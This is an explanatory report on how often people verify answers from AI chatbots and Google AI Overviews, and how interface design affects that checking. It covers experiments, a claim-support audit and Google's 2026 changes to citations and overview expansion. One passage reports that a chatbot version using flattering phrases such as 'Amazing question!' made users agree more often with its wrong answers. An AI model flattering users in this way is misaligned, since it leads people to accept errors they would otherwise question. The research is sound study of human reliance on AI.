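For all six questions, 82 participants opened a page that wasn't an AI tool. Another 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

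Participants checked selectively, but they were no more likely to open other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened ordinary web pages more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That impression helped them reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones.

Trust in chatbots was a much better predictor. People who trusted chatbots less were far more likely to open ordinary web pages. This supports the view that wary people check, and it is stronger evidence than a survey because the researchers recorded what people did. However, participants rated their trust after the six questions, so some may have trusted chatbots less because their checks had just exposed several mistakes.

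Checking did little to help people avoid the chatbot's errors. People's odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Those who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed in other ways too.

Yazan and colleagues think this happened because people anchored on the chatbot's answer and treated one page that agreed with it as enough confirmation. They didn't test this explanation, which would require a group that read web pages before seeing the chatbot's answer. Or the pages themselves may have been misleading. The researchers wrote most of the questions to exploit conflicts between sources, and chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common mistakes in search results. For example, several sources wrongly say elephants were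 first to pass the mirror test. A person could check carefully, find one of those sources and become more certain of the wrong answer. In the cost-benefit formula for checking, d, the chance that a check reveals the error, would then be low.

The experiment probably overstates how often people check. Participants had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for each question. Many others dropped out when they learned they had to install a tracking extension. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Some of them were surely not trying, but others may have been people who accept any answer an AI gives.

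Another reason the percentages don't apply to AI Overviews is that the chatbot's answer stood alone, whereas an overview has search result previews underneath that may contradict it. The finding that people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones is more likely to apply, because an error in fluent prose looks much like a fact in both kinds of answer.

Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people using the neutral version, although they checked about as much and were not measurably less accurate. Overviews usually have a plainer style, so this finding matters more for chatbots.

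### Why convincing errors go unchecked

Some people check an AI answer only when something looks wrong. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one person said they read the results and look further "if something seems off". Others said they routinely compared AI answers with other websites, and one complained that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

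Readers who check an overview only when something seems off will catch one that tells people to eat rocks, but they will miss a wrong date or a slightly wrong dose unless they already know roughly what the answer should be. People also tend to overestimate what they know, so they notice fewer reasons to check. In preparation for the experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They got 47% right but were 64% confident on average. The questions were difficult, and people may judge their knowledge better on everyday subjects.

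Links to sources don't seem to prompt much checking either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students could click on a reference or, in most of the chatbots, hover over it for a preview. Both rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still gave most of the chatbots average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5.

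Ouyang and Narechania's twelve students are too few to give reliable percentages, and cursor records miss people who only read the name of a source. In Cho and Lim's eye-tracking experiment, every student looked at the sources on every screen. But Ouyang and Narechania asked their students to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged them to open references. People reading an overview at home have no such instruction, so the low click rate in Pew's browsing records, about 1% of visits, is less surprising.

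### How often there is an error to catch

Whether unchecked answers do harm depends on how often they are wrong. In their audit of 98,020 claims from overviews, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sorted the claims into five groups:

| Content of the cited pages | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
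| Looser support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| No mention | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| Contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the cited pages described a loop around it) |
| Conflict between cited pages | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers call unsupported. A language model sorted the claims, and people who checked a sample of 100 of its classifications agreed with 98.

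An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even if none of the cited pages mention it. Support was especially low in the climate category, at about 48% of claims, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages. Since supported claims can also be false, the share of false claims could be higher or lower than 11%.

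Unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. Of all overviews, 42% had none, compared with about 22% if each of the roughly 13 claims in an average overview had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported. In 2.7% of overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. Most readers therefore saw an overview that was entirely or largely faithful to its sources, while a few saw one that was mostly unsupported, and little in the text distinguished the two.

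Health overviews were the most faithful, with support for 94.8% of their claims. This is reassuring, but the sample had only 74 health overviews, and even a faithful summary can leave out a warning. An audit of claims can't detect such omissions because it checks only the claims in the overview.

Other AI search tools may do worse. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the models' statements. That evaluation used different systems and standards, so the gap between the results doesn't show how much better Google's overviews are.

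### Good sources and faithful summaries

An AI overview can cite reputable sources and still misrepresent them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the credibility of the cited sites was only weakly related to how well they supported the claims. A reader who accepts an answer because it cites a familiar newspaper hasn't checked whether the newspaper reported the claim.

Only about a third of the cited domains were among the first five results, and nearly 30% were missing from the first page. The missing domains scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited domains that did appear there, averaging 0.757 compared with 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1, where Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41.

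Cited sites were also more credible than the first page as a whole, at 0.732 compared with 0.611. This is probably mainly because half of the links on the first page led to social media and other sites full of users' posts, compared with 14% of the overviews' sources. The first result, however, was slightly more credible on average than the overview's sources, so a reader who skips the overview and opens the first link usually loses no source quality. A reader who scrolls far down the page may end up on a less credible site.

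Aral and colleagues, however, had found that overviews cited less credible sites than ordinary results did. Their earlier study used different queries and sorted websites into broad classes instead of scoring them individually. The newer comparison also leaves out sites without a score, which account for about 40% of the overviews' citations. The safer conclusion is that the overviews' sources are roughly as good as the results near the top of the page, not clearly better.

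### Why error rates and click rates cannot be multiplied

In the revised version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people opened no outside page in 73% of searches with an overview. Multiplying that share by the 11% of claims that were unsupported, which gives 8%, is not a valid way to estimate how many of these searches mislead someone.

The result depends on what counts as an error. It falls to 2% if we count only the claims that a cited page contradicted, and rises to 42% if we use the 58% of overviews with at least one unsupported claim. None of these figures measures how often the claim a searcher needed was false. For example, a cook who wants to know whether to use soap on a pizza stone isn't misled by a wrong date in a later sentence about the history of pizza stones.

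Multiplying also assumes that people skip the sources equally often whether or not an overview contains errors. Suppose half of all searches are simple questions and half are difficult ones. The invented figures below keep the averages at 11% wrong and 73% without a visit:

| | Simple questions | Difficult questions | Wrong and unvisited, of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People open more pages for difficult questions | 2% wrong, 90% without a visit | 20% wrong, 56% without a visit | 6.5% |
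| People open fewer pages for difficult questions | 2% wrong, 56% without a visit | 20% wrong, 90% without a visit | 9.6% |

The two averages come from separate studies with very different queries, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

People who skip the sources don't necessarily believe the answer. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, 43% of people shown a false overview still answered correctly, while some others opened a page and still answered incorrectly. About a third of the people who saw only links were also wrong, so the false overview didn't cause every error among those who read it. It added about 23 wrong answers per 100 people.

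A better estimate would compare the harm from wrong overviews with the benefit of right ones:

change in correct answers = (share of overviews that are right × gain from a right one) − (share that are wrong × loss from a wrong one)

Suppose 5% of overviews are wrong on the point that matters, and each wrong one reduces correct answers by 23 per 100 people, as in the experiment. Wrong overviews would then reduce correct answers by about 1.2 per 100 searches. If a right overview adds 10 correct answers per 100 people, the other 95% of overviews add 9.5 per 100 searches, and people are better off overall even if they never check. Skitka's students gained from their mostly reliable flight aid in the same way. But if most people would have found the right answer anyway, and a right overview adds only one correct answer per 100 people, the gain is 0.95 and the overviews do slightly more harm than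 good.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but one wrong drug dose can outweigh a thousand correct film release dates, so researchers would have to do the calculation separately for different kinds of question. They could collect the data by hiding overviews at random, as Agarwal and Sen did. They would also need to save every overview Google produced and ask people after some of their searches what they had concluded.

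## Design changes that raise or lower checking

Whether people check an answer depends partly on how the page presents it. Links beside a sentence can make it quicker to check, marks on doubtful passages can show people what to check, and questions can slow people down before they accept the answer. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with chatbots. Google changed some of these features in 2026 but published little about the effects.

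### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers were a single sentence. Others came with a paragraph of explanation, three source links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

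| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but also took people some extra time.

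An AI Overview most resembles the last row because it has both an explanation and links. Adding sources to a wrong answer that had an explanation reduced agreement by about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement by 10 points.

If the AI is usually right, people would probably do worse with a bare answer and links than with an explanation as well. When Theta was right half the time, people answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with sources and an explanation. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted to each type of answer in the same way, those figures would be 69% and 74%. Adding the explanation improves accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

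Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% if there were no links. People who opened a source still got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the researchers judged the sources relevant and mostly accurate. People also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1).

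Unopened links seem to have reassured people. When Theta was wrong and people ignored its links, they rated its justification at 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with about 4.2 when it had no links. People who ignore links may be less critical to begin with, which could explain part of the gap. Those who ignored the links also agreed with wrong answers slightly less often than people who saw no links, so the higher ratings didn't lead to more mistakes here. All of these links worked, but Li and Aral found that links raised trust even when one of them was broken or irrelevant.

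Some people noticed errors without leaving the answer. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations that were consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, and putting sources above the explanation. The students in Cho and Lim's study noticed sources fastest in that position, but neither team tested whether more people would open them.

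*The impact of generative AI search result design on user perceptions* (Li, 2026) looks more directly at how the design of AI search results affects people's perceptions and whether they adopt the information. Adoption concerns reliance on the information, not whether people verify it.

### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

A general warning is the easiest feature to add and one of the least effective. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them about as much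 as before. Google's help page has a similarly general warning that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

Telling people where an AI answer might be wrong looks more promising than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after learning where the AI tended to fail. For example, a cook who read that websites disagree about using soap on pizza stones would know what to look up, while a general warning would give the cook no reason to doubt the advice about soap in particular.

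Another option is to express uncertainty in the answer itself. Kim and other colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment with a fictional AI search engine for medical questions. When answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Participants rarely opened the source links, so the wording seems to have improved their judgement without leading to much checking.

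Highlighting has had mixed results. In Li and Aral's experiment, it lowered trust, but people had no links to follow. Spatharioti and colleagues had more success with colour-coding in their AI tool for comparing products. The colours showed how confident the AI was in each fact, which helped people spot wrong information and make better decisions. Bo and colleagues gave 400 participants logic problems and estimation tasks to test a disclaimer, highlighting, and leaving people to work out the answer from the AI's reasoning. These features reduced overreliance, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

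Highlighting also needs to be accurate. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit, the average overview had about 13 claims, roughly 1.4 of them unsupported by the cited pages. If software flagged 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones, each overview would have about 1.1 correct warnings and 1.2 false alarms. People who looked up a few of the false alarms might start ignoring the highlighting.

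### Questions that slow people down

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and others had to click to see it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI only explained its suggestions. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

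The copilot that Bink and colleagues tested in *Can You Tell Me?* used questions for a similar purpose. It asked people how they would judge a source and taught *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about it. The copilot had no access to people's searches or results, so they had to type in anything they wanted help with.

The researchers predicted that people with the copilot would answer more accurately, feel more confident, view more results and make more searches than people who saw only links. The data supported none of these predictions. People with the copilot averaged 1.39 searches, compared with 1.35 for people with the false overview alone and 1.17 for people with only links, but these differences could be due to chance.

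The copilot may even have reduced checking, since people who had it were less likely to open a page than people who saw the same false overview without it. Their conversations took about three minutes of a study the researchers expected to last seven, so many may have felt they had done enough by the time they reached the search results. People with longer conversations were somewhat more likely to answer correctly, but that could also be chance.

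Opinions of the copilot varied. One participant wrote, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Another complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". The experiment had only one task, so it couldn't show whether the lessons helped on later searches. Some people needed more than a reminder to think. One treated HTTPS in a web address as a sign that a site was trustworthy, although it only means that the connection is encrypted.

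A search engine that slows people down also risks losing them. Many people left Agarwal and Sen's experiment to avoid AI Mode. Although AI Mode isn't designed to make people think, this shows how readily users abandon a search page that hinders them.

The extra step would be easier to justify if it appeared only on serious questions. In the earlier invented example, checking a trivia answer was worth 4.5 cents and checking a drug dose was worth $90. At $20 an hour, a prompt that takes 15 seconds to read costs about 8 cents of the user's time. On the trivia question, that is more than the checking would be worth even if everyone obeyed the prompt. On the drug dose, the prompt would be worth its cost if it led about one person in a thousand to check. However, none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared risky and routine topics in the same experiment, so we don't know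 whether people would respond to such prompts more when the stakes are high.

### Links and labels in 2026

In May 2026, Google began placing more links next to the text they relate to (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). On a desktop, hovering over one of these links shows a small preview with details such as the website's name or the page's title. Budaraju explained that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads.

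The new links should make it easier to match a claim to its source, which some of Cho and Lim's students seemed to struggle with. But readers can recognise a site without checking the claim, and the preview might make visiting the site seem unnecessary.

Google also started labelling links from news sites that the user subscribes to. Later in May, it extended a similar label to *Preferred Sources*, websites that users pick as favourites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search* confirmed that the labels were coming to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and reported that users had chosen more than 345,000 different sources, up from about 90,000.

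Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* says people are twice as likely to click through to a Preferred Source, but doesn't explain how the company made the comparison. People probably clicked on their favourite sites more often even before Google labelled them, so the label may have added little. According to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*, the label seemed to appear only when users hovered over the sources or looked at the panel beside the overview, so someone who never looks at sources wouldn't see it.

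Another change from the same announcement may be more useful for verification. Google added a "Highly Cited" badge to more articles on the results page and began to indicate when an article refers to one with the badge. A reader who sees that two articles rely on the same report can tell that they don't independently confirm each other.

Google also tested different places for citations. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Huge Block of Citations at Bottom of AI Overviews* (2026) described a March test with large link cards below the overview instead of beside it. In July, the site's *Google AI Mode & ChatGPT Tests Bottom Card Citations* (2026) reported that AI Mode had moved its citation cards to the bottom for some product listings, and that ChatGPT was testing a box of citations that opened on a click. In September, Google tested a narrower source panel beside AI Overviews, according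 to the site's *Google Tests Thinner AI Overview Citations Panel* (2026). In another AI Mode test, some links opened a card first, so reaching the website took a second click.

Search marketers spotted these tests, and the reports contain no data on clicks. Earlier research suggests that placing sources at the end would reduce checking. Students in Cho and Lim's study were slowest to notice sources below the text, and most users in Indig and van Buskirk's study read only the top third of an overview. Larger cards could offset some of this effect because they are easier to see.

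### Overviews that open in full

A bigger change came in late August 2026, when some AI Overviews began opening at full length without a click on "Show more". Google confirmed the change to Search Engine Roundtable, saying overviews "may dynamically expand" where its systems judge this most useful (*Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button*, 2026). If the user has already started scrolling past the overview, Google cancels the expansion so they don't lose their place.

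Schoon noted in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* that expanded overviews appeared consistently in searches for definitions. Kerns found the same on desktops, where many of them filled the browser window, but phones still showed the shortened version at the end of August. Expanded overviews also appeared in other searches. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) relayed two examples from the search consultant Glenn Gabe on "your money or your life" topics, Google's term for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm.

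Expanding an AI overview pushes the first organic result further down the page. Suppose a browser window shows 800 pixels of the page, and the search box and filters take up the first 150. With a shortened overview of 400 pixels, the first result starts at 550 pixels and is visible without scrolling. If the overview expands to 1,200 pixels, the result starts at 1,350, and the user has to scroll about two-thirds of a screen before its title appears.

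People are then less likely to notice a preview that contradicts the overview, as they are on a phone. Another reason for concern is that Kim and colleagues found explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, although they compared answers with and without explanations, not long explanations with short ones.

Automatic expansion could also help some people check sources, because it shows warnings and links that used to be hidden behind "Show more". It may make the organic results easier to reach for people who would have clicked that button anyway. Since at least January, the button had opened a layer over the results that users had to close to return to them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026). When an overview expands by itself, the results stay on the page below it.

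No published study appears to have measured how expansion affects checking. Agarwal and Sen collected their data months before the change. Google said its research showed that people find Search more helpful with expanding overviews and "engage deeper in follow-up exploration", but gave no figures. The expanded overview ends with the "Ask anything" box, so some of that exploration may be more questions to AI Mode, which could repeat the overview's mistakes.
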